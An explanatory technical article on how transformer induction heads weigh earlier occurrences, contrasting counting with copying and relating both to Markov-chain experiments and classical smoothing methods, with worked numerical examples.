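# Counting and Copying in Induction Heads: Markov-Chain Toy Models and Language Models

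## Two rules for predicting from earlier occurrences

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that finds earlier occurrences of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of the tokens that came right after them. If a text has contained "Mrs Dursley" twice, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, working with models of only two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found induction heads in every one with more than one layer.

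A continuation is the token that came directly after an earlier occurrence. The continuations agree in the Dursley text, but they often differ, and then a model needs a rule for predicting from them. It can count, giving every earlier occurrence the same weight, so that each continuation gets a probability equal to its frequency. Or it can copy the continuation of the latest occurrence and ignore the rest. Small transformers learn to count when trained on random Markov chains, which are sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. Accounts of language models usually describe copying.

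### Tokens, attention and softmax

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector initially encodes only the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. The model then computes its prediction from the vector at the last position.

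Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the computation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. From the current position a head computes a vector called the query, and from each position up to and including the current one it computes a key. The product of the query with the key at position j, after some scaling, is a score s_j. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

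a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The head computes a "value" vector from each of the same positions and outputs the average of these vectors, using these weights. The model adds that output to the vector at the current position.

Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores. A position that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and positions with equal scores get equal weights. If four positions out of a hundred match and each scores 5 points above the other 96, the four together get 86% of the attention. With a lead of 10 points, they get 99.9%, split equally among them.

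The weights also have to sum to one even when nothing in the text matches. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head without a match attends to a special token at the start of the text. They note that value vectors at such positions are small, so the head moves almost no information. Later work calls such a position an attention sink.

### The two-layer circuit

A single head in an ordinary first layer cannot do induction. To predict B after "A B … A", the head has to attend from the second A to B, but the layer's input vector at B contains no information about the A before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this lack of shared information as the reason the task needs two attention layers.

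*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner et al., 2026) traces the circuit on the sequence "a b c a b". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. The position holding c then also records that b came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the final b and its keys from these records of the previous token. The query matches the key at c, so the head attends to c and passes c on to the output. The circuit doesn't use the meaning of the tokens, so it works on random strings too.

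Olsson and colleagues tested whether the predecessor record is what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which supplies the record without a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer context, then showed the jump in performance that otherwise requires two layers. Models may also produce the same behaviour in other ways. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they saw evidence of a circuit in which an earlier head retrieves the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

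### The matching rule and the weighting rule

In the simplest versions of this circuit, where the output is just a weighted average of the tokens attended to, the prediction has a short formula. Write x_j for the token at position j. Then

p(m) = sum of a_j over all positions j where x_j = m

The probability of token m is the total attention on positions that hold m. In a full language model, the formula describes one head's contribution, which the model adds to the contributions of other heads and layers before computing probabilities.

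The formula's prediction depends on the choice of matching rule, which determines which positions qualify, and weighting rule, which sets how the head divides its attention among them.

The simplest matching rule is that the token before position j must equal the current token. Stricter rules compare the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with an extra head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that some induction heads can match on more context. Looser rules compare meanings. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues tested an induction head on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, often skipping lines that shared a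 word but had the wrong pattern. This figure measures matching, but not how the head divided its attention among the correct lines.

Suppose n positions match exactly. Counting gives each a weight of 1/n, and the formula becomes the one that *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) gives for Markov chains. It divides the number of times m followed the current token by the number of times any token followed it. Copying the latest match puts a weight of 1 on the most recent matching position, and copying the first match puts it on the earliest. The previous-token head works the same way in all three cases.

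Counting is in one respect simpler than copying the latest match, because the head's scores need to depend only on whether a position matches. All exact matches then tie, and softmax splits the attention evenly between them. Copying the latest match also requires part of the score to depend on position. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that even counting is exact only in a limit, since some attention always goes to positions that match partly or not at all when exact matches outscore them by a finite amount.

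### A worked example

Suppose the current token is A and A has occurred four times before. The tokens that followed it were B, B, B and C, in that order, at distances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens from the current position. Assume also that the head's attention to non-matching positions is negligible.

Counting gives B a probability of 0.75 and C 0.25. Copying the latest match gives C a probability of 1, and copying the first match gives B a probability of 1.

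Now each token of distance lowers the attention score by 0.05. Some real models have a penalty of this form. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press et al., 2021) introduced ALiBi, which subtracts from each score an amount proportional to distance. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) restates a penalty of m per token as multiplying the unnormalised weight by exp(−m) for each token of distance. With m = 0.05, that factor is about 0.95 per token, or 0.61 for every ten tokens. After normalisation, the four continuations have weights of 0.102, 0.167, 0.276 and 0.455, so B gets about 0.55 and C about 0.45.

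Other penalties fill in the range:

| Score lost per token of distance | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (distance raises the score) | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| 0 (counting) | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 0.10 | 0.356 | 0.644 |
| 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A head can therefore weight all occurrences equally, which is counting, or put all the weight on the latest match, which is copying, or do something in between. Favoring late occurrences is called recency bias. A head can also favor early occurrences, which is called primacy bias and at its extreme means copying the first match.

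The most probable token is a poor guide to where a head falls between the two rules. B remains the most probable token until the penalty reaches about 0.061, so a head with a clear recency bias can make the same top prediction as a head that counts. B is also the top prediction of a head that copies the first match.

Spacing matters as much as the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 and the four continuations at distances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, C gets a probability of 0.27, close to the 0.25 that counting would give. At distances of 400, 300, 200 and 100, it gets 0.993. The same head, with the same weights, would therefore look like a counter in a short prompt and a copier in a long document.

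A preference for C can come from a better match rather than from recency. Suppose that the first three occurrences read "the A" and the fourth "my A", and that the text now ends in "my A". A head that matches on two tokens finds only the fourth occurrence, so it predicts C under every weighting rule. To isolate the weighting, an experimenter has to hold the quality of the matches constant.

### What counts as evidence

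Published definitions do not settle which rule induction heads follow. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) write that the heads described by Elhage and colleagues (2021) retrieve what followed the most recent occurrence, whereas their own heads use all previous occurrences. But Elhage and colleagues wrote of "previous examples of the present token", in the plural, and did not specify how to weight them. Nichani and colleagues describe an induction head as copying the token after "the previous occurrence" in their introduction, but as averaging over all previous occurrences in their section on Markov chains. The usual test for induction heads does not help distinguish the rules either, because it shows the model a random sequence twice, so most tokens have only one earlier occurrence to match.

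How a given head or model weighs conflicting matches is therefore an empirical question, and three kinds of evidence bear on it.

The most direct evidence is where the head attends. If the matches are equally good, the attention weights on them are the weighting rule. Summary measures can hide this rule, though. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, compares attention to continuations with what uniform attention would give, and finds an average of 3.7 times as much in an ordinary 12-layer transformer. A head that spreads its attention over four continuations would get the same score as one that puts the same total on the latest. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use the entropy of the weights to estimate how many positions a head effectively attends to. In the B, B, B, C example, one standard version of that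 measure, the exponential of the entropy, gives 4 for counting, 1 for copying and about 3.5 for the penalty of 0.05. It would also give 1 for a head that attended only to the first match instead of the latest.

Attention weights also don't measure how much information moves. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute very little. And a head can attend in a perfectly regular way while the rest of the model hardly uses its output.

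The second kind of evidence is the model's predictions, which are the closest to what a user would notice. However, different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. A 0.55 to 0.45 split could come from one head with a moderate recency bias, or from averaging the outputs of two heads, one that counts and one that copies the latest match, with about 73% of the weight on the counting head. Much ordinary text also doesn't distinguish between the rules. Olsson and colleagues found that, as induction heads formed during training, their model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter*, because it now predicted "Dursley". This demonstrates induction, but "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", so counting, copying the latest match and copying the first all make the same mistake.

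The third kind of evidence comes from ablation, which means removing the head, or some other part of the circuit, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues regard it as by far their strongest evidence. In small models without the feed-forward layers of a standard transformer, they found that almost all the benefit of earlier context came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, and they warn that removing one of two heads that do similar work can understate its importance. When Kim removed the three strongest previous-token heads from the 12-layer transformer, prediction error rose by 0.300 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) on tokens that completed a pair seen more than 64 positions earlier, and by 0.096 on tokens in general. Removing control heads that attended little to the previous token raised prediction error on the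 repeated pairs by 0.018.

Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on English, reset its vocabulary-specific parts and trained it again. Its advantage over a fresh model rose and faded in step with induction heads. Because this was only a correlation, they then transplanted the induction circuit, together with the model's first layer, into an otherwise random network. This recovered 79% of the advantage, while transplanting the first layer with six random heads recovered 37%. When they re-initialised the circuit and first layer in the original model, 6% of the advantage remained.

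Results like these show that a model relies on the circuit, but not how it weights earlier occurrences, because counting and copying both need the predecessor records and fail without them. Ablation can distinguish the two only if the test text contains earlier occurrences with different continuations and the experimenter records which continuation loses probability when the head is removed.

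## Small transformers trained on random Markov chains learn to count

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which the same token has many different continuations. The best predictor for this task has a simple formula, so one can compare it with the rule the models learned.

### The task

In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it, and the possible tokens are the chain's states. A chain with k states has a transition matrix, a k-by-k table in which each row lists the probability of every possible next state given one current state.

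For each training sequence, Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix, usually with two or three states, and generated 100 tokens from it. They drew each row from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of probabilities for the next state equally likely. With two states, the first probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the matrix changes with every sequence, the model has to estimate the transition probabilities from earlier tokens in the same sequence instead of memorising them.

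Some toy tasks don't distinguish counting from copying. Edelman and colleagues contrast their task with an earlier one by Bietti and colleagues, in which certain trigger tokens have a single fixed continuation throughout a sequence. Both rules make the same prediction after a trigger token, but their predictions usually differ in a random Markov chain.

A blog post by Edelman and colleagues gives an example in which the tokens are 0, 1 and 2. Each digit is one token:

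101120211011112

A predictor with no information would give each token a probability of 1/3. One that counts tokens regardless of what came before them would favour 1, which fills nine of the fifteen positions. One that counts continuations uses only what followed the two earlier 2s, a 0 and then a 1, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. One that copies the latest match gives 1 all the probability. The chain produced a 0. A single draw proves little, but it illustrates why copying is risky. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so it is infinite when that probability is zero.

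### The best predictor

Suppose the current token has occurred N times before, and token m followed it c_m times. If the unknown row of the matrix is (p_1, …, p_k), the probability of those continuations is

p_1^(c_1) × p_2^(c_2) × … × p_k^(c_k)

All rows were equally likely before the sequence began, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of a row given the observed continuations is proportional to this product. The result is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters c_1 + 1, …, c_k + 1.

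The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of p_m over this distribution. The integral of the product over all possible rows is c_1! × … × c_k! / (N + k − 1)!. Multiplying the product by p_m raises both c_m and N by one, which multiplies the integral by (c_m + 1) / (N + k). The average is therefore

P(next token is m) = (c_m + 1) / (N + k)

or, in words, count plus one over visits plus k. D'Angelo and colleagues identify this rule as Laplace smoothing. It adds a pseudo-count of one to every continuation, including those that have never occurred.

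In the earlier example, B followed A three times and C followed it once. If A, B and C are the only tokens, k is 3 and the best prediction is 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A. The raw frequencies are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

The formula is very slightly off for the sequences used in the experiments. Edelman and colleagues drew the first token from the chain's long-run distribution of states, and the formula ignores the small amount of information that token carries about the matrix. They note that the difference becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

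### Why the order of the continuations doesn't matter

The formula depends on how often each continuation occurred, but not on when, because the matrix stays fixed within a sequence. For example, the continuations B, B, B, C and C, B, B, B both have probability p_B³ × p_C, whatever the row is. The order therefore can't be evidence for one row over another, and the latest occurrence is no more informative than the first.

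A recency bias therefore uses the data less efficiently. The variance of a weighted frequency is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.25 for four equal weights and 0.32 for the weights in the worked example with a penalty of 0.05 per token (0.102, 0.167, 0.276 and 0.455). The estimate with the penalty is as noisy as an equal average of 3.1 observations, whereas copying the latest match uses only one observation.

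The waste gets worse in long sequences. An estimate with equal weights keeps improving as observations accumulate, but if A recurs every ten tokens and the penalty is 0.05 per token, the penalized estimate never becomes more precise than an equal average of about four observations.

Recent occurrences would deserve more weight if the transition probabilities changed over the sequence, as the statistics of ordinary text do. Counting what followed the current token is also sufficient only because the rows are independent, so what follows B gives no information about what follows A. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on 64-state chains in which all rows of a chain shared a preference for certain tokens. When a token appeared for the first time, with no earlier continuations to count, the model still beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits in one setting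 (a bit is about 0.69 nats). In chains without the shared preference, the gain was below 0.0005 bits. The transformers evidently learned to use information from other rows when those rows were informative.

### A two-layer transformer that counts

Edelman and colleagues prove by construction that two attention layers with one head each can compute the frequencies. The vector at each position has 3k entries, divided into three blocks of k. Block 1 holds the token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place for that token and 0s elsewhere. Blocks 2 and 3 start out empty. The weights do the following:

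| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | takes the current token from block 1 and multiplies it by c | does the same |
| Key matrix | zero | takes the previous token from block 2 |
| Positional vectors | all ones for the position one back, zero for others | zero |
| Value matrix | copies block 1 into block 2 | copies block 1 into block 3 |

In layer 1, the query at position i is c times a one-hot vector. The key matrix contributes nothing, so the attention score is the product of the query and the positional vector, which is c for the position directly before i and 0 for every other position. With a large c, softmax puts almost all the weight on the previous position, and the value matrix writes that position's token into block 2. Each position now holds its own token in block 1 and the previous token in block 2.

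In layer 2, the query is again c times the current token, but the key at position j is now the predecessor stored in block 2. The product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. After the usual scaling by the square root of the vector's length, the score is s = c/√(3k) at every position whose predecessor matches the current token, and 0 elsewhere. With n matches among T positions, each match gets the weight

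e^s / (n e^s + T − n)

This approaches 1/n as s grows. The value matrix copies the token at each attended position into block 3, so block 3 holds the average of n one-hot vectors. Its entry for token m is the number of matches followed by m, divided by n. A final output matrix uses only block 3.

The zeros in layer 2's positional vectors give a match three tokens back the same score as a match ninety tokens back, so the layer weights all matches equally.

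In the fifteen-token example above, the final 2 matches positions 6 and 8, which hold a 0 and a 1. With c = 3, the score at those positions is 1, and each gets about 15% of the attention. The other 70% goes to tokens that never followed a 2. With c = 30, the score is 10, the two matches get just under 50% each, and the output is almost exactly 1/2 for 0, 1/2 for 1 and nothing for 2.

The construction has a small flaw at the start of the sequence. The first token has no predecessor, so the layer-1 head can attend only to that token and records it as its own predecessor. Whenever the current token matches the first, the circuit therefore counts one transition that never happened. The error shrinks as the number of real transitions grows.

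Nichani and colleagues arrived at the same circuit in parallel work. In symbols, their formula for the frequency of a candidate token s′ after the current token s_T is

f(s′) = |{i : s_(i−1) = s_T and s_i = s′}| / |{i : s_(i−1) = s_T}|

where the bars stand for the number of positions in the set. They also prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer finds this solution. In the proof, the score that separates matches from other positions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length. A logarithm is about what the softmax formula calls for, because e^s has to outweigh a number of non-matching positions that grows with T. They prove, too, that the trained model estimates chains unlike those in its training data, provided that none of the transition probabilities is too close to zero.

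### What trained models do

Edelman and colleagues trained models with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and vectors of 16 entries. Each run took under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The models first gave all tokens equal probability, then matched the probabilities to overall token frequencies, and finally switched abruptly to counting continuations.

The attention patterns at the end of training match the construction. In one sequence that ends in a 2, the first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, and the second-layer head attends from the final 2 to the tokens that followed the four earlier 2s. Edelman and colleagues show the attention weights as lines of varying intensity, without numerical values, so their picture is better evidence for the matching rule than for the equal weighting.

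The predictions are better evidence of equal weighting. At the last token, all the two-layer models' predictions came close to the best predictor's, and training curves were similar across ten random seeds. The result also held with eight states and longer sequences. One-layer models never did noticeably better than predicting from overall token frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

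A strong recency bias would have prevented this. With three states and 33 earlier occurrences of the current token, the best predictor loses about 0.03 nats on average from not knowing the true row, while a predictor limited to four observations loses about 0.12 nats. But a mild bias would increase the loss much less and could go unnoticed in a loss curve.

Two other groups looked at the weights that could produce a recency bias, and in both cases training didn't produce one. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified transformer with a learnable positional bias in each layer. The second layer's bias, which could have favoured recent matches, stayed at zero throughout training. The models that Nichani and colleagues trained could also learn positional terms in the second layer, but these stayed small while the part that compares the current token with the stored predecessors grew.

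Feder and Urbanke ran a test that penalises counting. They trained a transformer on sequences in which each token encoded the states of two independent chains, with transition matrices that stayed fixed throughout. In the test sequences, they replaced both matrices after 256 tokens without signalling the change. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source keeps giving the outdated transitions full weight. After 1,024 tokens, its expected extra loss was 0.345 bits, compared with 0.350 for the transformer. A head with a strong recency bias would have largely discounted the old transitions by then and lost less.

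Gibson and colleagues ablated a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average. The connections that mattered formed the same induction circuit. Models restricted to slightly altered versions of their traced circuits kept much of their performance.

Learning to count depends on variety in the training data. When Gibson and colleagues drew training sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains, models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised the matrices. These models used the sequence to identify the chain and formed no induction head. Models trained on more chains learned to count, but with fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains they would eventually switch to memorising if training continued. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports thresholds in training set size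 and model size above which transformers estimate transitions from context. In Edelman and colleagues' task, models cannot rely on memorisation because the supply of new matrices is unlimited.

### Proportions without totals

A head that counts perfectly still lacks something the best predictor needs. Softmax weights sum to one whether there are four matches or forty, so the head's output contains the proportions but not the number of observations behind them. With three possible tokens, A, B and C, the difference looks like this:

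| Continuations of A so far | Head's output for B, C, A | Best prediction for B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 B, 1 C | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| 30 B, 10 C | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |

The head produces the same output in the last two rows, although the best predictions differ. After a single observation, its output is equivalent to a prediction with probability 1.

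The experiments of Edelman and colleagues are a weak test of this limit because they measured predictions at the end of 100-token sequences with few states. By then the current token has usually occurred dozens of times, so one pseudo-count per token makes little difference. The limit matters more near the beginning of a sequence or with many states. A model can partly get around this limit by leaving some attention on the beginning-of-sequence token, which then works like a set of pseudo-counts.

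Edelman and colleagues also studied a minimal model without a softmax in its second layer. It adds up matches instead of averaging them, so it outputs raw counts, such as 3 and 1 or 30 and 10. This preserves the totals but makes it harder to get the right probabilities, because the model exponentiates its outputs. Without rescaling, counts of 3 and 1 become odds of about 7 to 1, while counts of 30 and 10 become odds of almost 500 million to 1.

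### Frequencies are not logits

Exponentiation causes trouble for frequencies as well. A transformer's final outputs are logits, which a last softmax turns into probabilities. To give B and C probabilities in proportion to their frequencies f_B and f_C, the model needs logits equal to the logarithms of the frequencies. An averaging head supplies the frequencies themselves. The output matrix can multiply them by a constant, the gain a, and the odds of B against C are then

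exp(a × (f_B − f_C))

The correct odds are f_B / f_C. The first expression depends on the difference between the frequencies and the second on their ratio, so no single gain can make them agree everywhere. A gain of 2.2 is right for frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25 but not for more lopsided ones:

| Frequencies of B and C | Correct odds | Odds with a gain of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
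| 0.75, 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 9 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 |

Raising the gain to 2.75 fixes the third row, but then 0.75 against 0.25 becomes about 4 to 1.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in a footnote. They correct it by changing the output from x to ax + b, which they say comes close to the best possible loss in practice. The constant b shifts all logits equally and cancels in the softmax, so only the factor a changes the predictions.

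A two-state calculation shows why the approximation is so good here. Suppose the head outputs the true probabilities of a row drawn uniformly at random. The best gain is then about 2.6, and multiplying by this gain instead of taking a logarithm adds only 0.005 nats to the average loss. Large errors occur in rows where one transition is almost certain, and uniform sampling seldom produces such rows. Exponentiation also helps with unseen continuations. With three tokens and a gain of 2.2, frequencies of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.22 and 0.13, so the unseen token gets nearly the 1/7 it should have.

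Other work avoids the problem or gives the model a way to solve it. Nichani and colleagues treat the head's output directly as probabilities, adding a small constant so that an unseen continuation doesn't make the loss infinite. Their proof that training leads to counting therefore applies to a model without the final exponentiation. In Feder and Urbanke's account, attention accumulates the statistics and the feed-forward layers learn to turn them into a forecast. Unlike a single gain, a feed-forward layer can approximate a logarithm.

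The mismatch is much worse with a large vocabulary. Suppose a head alone had to produce predictions over 50,000 tokens, starting from equal logits. To give a probability of one half to a continuation that had followed every earlier occurrence, it would need a gain of about 10.8. The same gain would turn frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25 into odds of more than 200 to 1. The predictions would look as if the model simply chose the most frequent continuation, even though the head's attention reflected the exact counts.

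## Toy-model heads that smooth their counts

The two-layer counting circuit is exact only in the limit of an infinite match score. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) built a version for longer contexts that is also exact only in this limit. They wrote that it was "even unclear which estimator transformers learn at finite sequence lengths". In answer, D'Angelo and colleagues propose that transformers learn to use the attention that a finite score leaves on other positions to improve predictions when exact matches are scarce.

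### Longer contexts leave fewer matches

In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, called the context. With five possible tokens, there are 5 contexts of one token, 25 of two and 125 of three. If all contexts are equally common, a 32-token sequence contains on average about 6 earlier occurrences of the current one-token context, 1.2 of the two-token context and 0.2 of the three-token context. The two-token context has no earlier occurrence about 29% of the time.

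If the current two-token context has not appeared before, strict counting has no observations to use, and a single earlier occurrence is hardly better. Matching on only one token would give six observations, but these mix several two-token contexts that may have different continuations.

Varre and colleagues saw a small transformer pass through this shorter-context rule while training on sequences from order-2 chains with five tokens. Both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly at first, then focused on the previous token. Only after a plateau did one of them shift to the token two back. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient nearly vanishes at such shorter-context solutions when sequences are long and weights are large, which would explain why progress stalls there.

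### Smoothing before transformers

Language modellers had the same problem when they estimated word probabilities from counts. They addressed it with smoothing methods, which move some probability from continuations that have occurred to those that haven't.

The simplest remedy adds a constant α to every count. If the context has occurred N times, token m followed it c_m times and the vocabulary has V tokens, the estimate is

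P(m) = (c_m + α) / (N + αV)

With α = 1, this is the add-one rule that is optimal for one-token contexts with uniformly drawn rows.

Interpolation, which goes back to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980, averages the frequencies for contexts of different lengths. A model might give 60% of the weight to what followed the last two words, 30% to what followed the last word and 10% to overall word frequencies. MacKay and Peto (1995) describe this as a "kludge" that many word-prediction models used. Back-off, which Katz published in 1987, uses the longest context that has occurred before and uses a shorter one only for words that haven't followed the longer one.

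Fixed interpolation weights ignore how much evidence there is for each context. Peto, in *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models*, compares them with a Bayesian formula in which the weights depend on the count:

P(i after j) = α/(F_j + α) × m_i + F_j/(F_j + α) × f(i after j)

Here F_j is the number of times word j has occurred, f is the observed frequency of i after j, and m_i is an estimate for word i that doesn't depend on j. With α = 4, the observed frequency gets half the weight after four occurrences and 91% after forty. If there are also four possible words, each with m_i = 1/4, the formula reduces to add-one smoothing.

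In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman tested several smoothing methods on different corpora and amounts of training data. They introduced two interpolation methods, a variant of Jelinek and Mercer's and a simpler linear interpolation, and both outperformed the existing methods.

### The soft-matching estimator

D'Angelo and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that smooths through its attention weights. The first layer has k heads, each of which copies the token at one particular distance, so every position holds a record of the k tokens before it. The second layer compares this record with the last k tokens of the sequence. If the two contexts agree at place r, where r = 1 is the most recent token, the attention score rises by β_r. After softmax exponentiates the scores, position j has the unnormalised weight

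w_j = exp(sum of β_r over all places r where the contexts agree)

The prediction in their Proposition 3.1 is then, in slightly different notation,

P(m) = (e^κ/V + sum of w_j over positions where x_j = m) / (e^κ + sum of w_j over all positions)

The sums cover positions that have a full context before them. A position with no agreement has weight 1, and each agreement multiplies the weight by e^(β_r), so weights grow exponentially with the overlap. The term e^κ is the weight of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The construction represents this token as an even mixture of all V tokens, so it adds e^κ/V to every token's numerator. Without a BOS token, both κ terms disappear.

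As the β values grow, exact matches get all the attention among ordinary positions, and the head becomes a strict counter. If there are no exact matches, the best partial matches get that attention instead, so the head backs off to shorter contexts without a separate rule. With moderate β values, it mixes all levels of agreement. Unlike classical interpolation, it also uses contexts that agree on an older token but not the latest one.

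The weights depend on whether two tokens are the same, but not on which tokens they are. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an idealised form of gradient descent preserves this property in their simplified architecture if the initial weights treat all tokens alike and relabelling the tokens doesn't change how likely sequences are. Their Markov chains meet the second condition but English doesn't, so the proof doesn't rule out a head in a language model that also counts tokens with similar meanings as partial matches.

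### The same counts under three rules

Suppose contexts are one token long and there are four possible tokens, A, B, C and D. The current token, A, appeared four times earlier, followed three times by B and once by C. Another sixteen positions don't match, and each of the four tokens appears at four of them. There is no BOS token, and the match score β is 3.

Each matching position has weight e³, or about 20.1, and each non-matching position has weight 1. The weights add up to 4e³ + 16, or about 96.3. B has three matching and four non-matching positions, so its probability is (3e³ + 4)/(4e³ + 16), or about 0.67.

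| Rule | B | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft matching, score 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A non-matching position counts for about a twentieth of a match. Each token has four such positions, which give it a pseudo-count of 0.2, so the estimate for B is (3 + 0.2)/(4 + 0.8), again 0.67. This is also an interpolation that puts 79% of the weight on what followed A, where B has a frequency of 0.75, and 21% on all twenty positions, where B has a frequency of 0.35.

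The order of the four continuations makes no difference, because equally good matches get equal weights. Soft matching loosens the matching rule but leaves the weighting rule unchanged, so the head still counts, giving fractional credit for imperfect matches.

With longer contexts, the fractional credit for partial matches can outweigh an exact match. In an example with five tokens and the context "B A", agreement on A scores 2 and agreement on B scores 1. The exact context has occurred once before, followed by C. A has also occurred five times after a token other than B, followed by D three times and C twice. Five more positions match only the older token, B, and twenty match neither, with the five tokens equally common in each of these two groups. Strict counting gives C a probability of 1. Soft matching gives C 0.46 and D 0.32, because it also counts what followed A in other contexts.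 Without the one exact match, D would lead with 0.41 to C's 0.30.

### The match score has to grow with the sequence

Soft matching without a BOS token has a weakness in long sequences, because the non-matching positions that dilute the matches increase along with them. If every count in the one-token example is ten times larger, with 40 matches and 160 other positions, B still gets 0.67. Add-one smoothing would give B 0.70 and move towards 0.75 as evidence accumulated.

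The match score therefore has to rise with sequence length to keep the pseudo-counts constant. For one-token contexts and sequences of length T, D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation

β = ln(1 + (T − 2)/(αV))

For two-token contexts, a five-token vocabulary and α = 1, their approximation gives a score of about 1.6 per agreeing token at length 32 and 4.4 at length 1,024. A position that agrees on one token therefore gets 4.8 times the weight of one that agrees on neither in the short sequence, and 85 times in the long one. They do not determine which parameters are exactly optimal.

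### The BOS token as a set of pseudo-counts

A BOS token avoids this problem because each sequence has only one, however long it gets. To reproduce add-α smoothing, D'Angelo and colleagues give the BOS token αV times the weight of an exact match and let the match score go to infinity, so that the weight on partial matches goes to zero.

In the four-token example with α = 1, the BOS token weighs as much as four matches, so with four matches in the context it gets half the attention. It contributes an even mixture of the four tokens, which adds 0.125 to each probability. The three matches followed by B add another 0.375 to B's probability, for a total of 0.5, the same as in add-one smoothing. With forty matches, the BOS token would get 9% of the attention. Its share therefore reflects the number of observations, which can't be recovered from the frequencies alone.

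The BOS token's share of the attention can be very large when there are few matches. With two-token contexts and a vocabulary of five tokens, the BOS token needs as much weight as five exact matches. A 32-token sequence has 1.2 matches on average, in which case the BOS token would take about 80% of the attention. High attention to the BOS token can therefore be part of a good estimate, even though it looks like a sign that the head is inactive.

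The simplified transformer treats the head's output as probabilities, so mixing in an even distribution over tokens directly raises the probability of unseen ones. A language model instead adds the head's output to other contributions and applies a final softmax, where raising all logits equally has no effect. Attention to the BOS token would therefore smooth the prediction only by shrinking the head's contribution. Small value vectors at the BOS position, which Elhage and colleagues described, would have the same effect.

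### What the trained transformers learned

D'Angelo and colleagues ran their experiments on order-2 chains with five tokens and drew the transition probabilities in two ways. Under the independent prior, they draw a separate row of probabilities for each of the 25 two-token contexts from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes add-one smoothing the best predictor. Under the hierarchical prior, they first draw a row for each single token, then draw each two-token context's row from a distribution centered on the row for its latest token. Contexts that end in the same token therefore tend to have similar continuations.

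They compared three kinds of model. The first is the construction itself, with the match scores either set by formula or trained and everything else fixed. The second is a simplified transformer with the same architecture and trained weights, whose layers append their outputs to the vector instead of adding them. The third is a standard two-layer transformer with 64-entry vectors, a feed-forward block and learned positional biases. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token distribution, which is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

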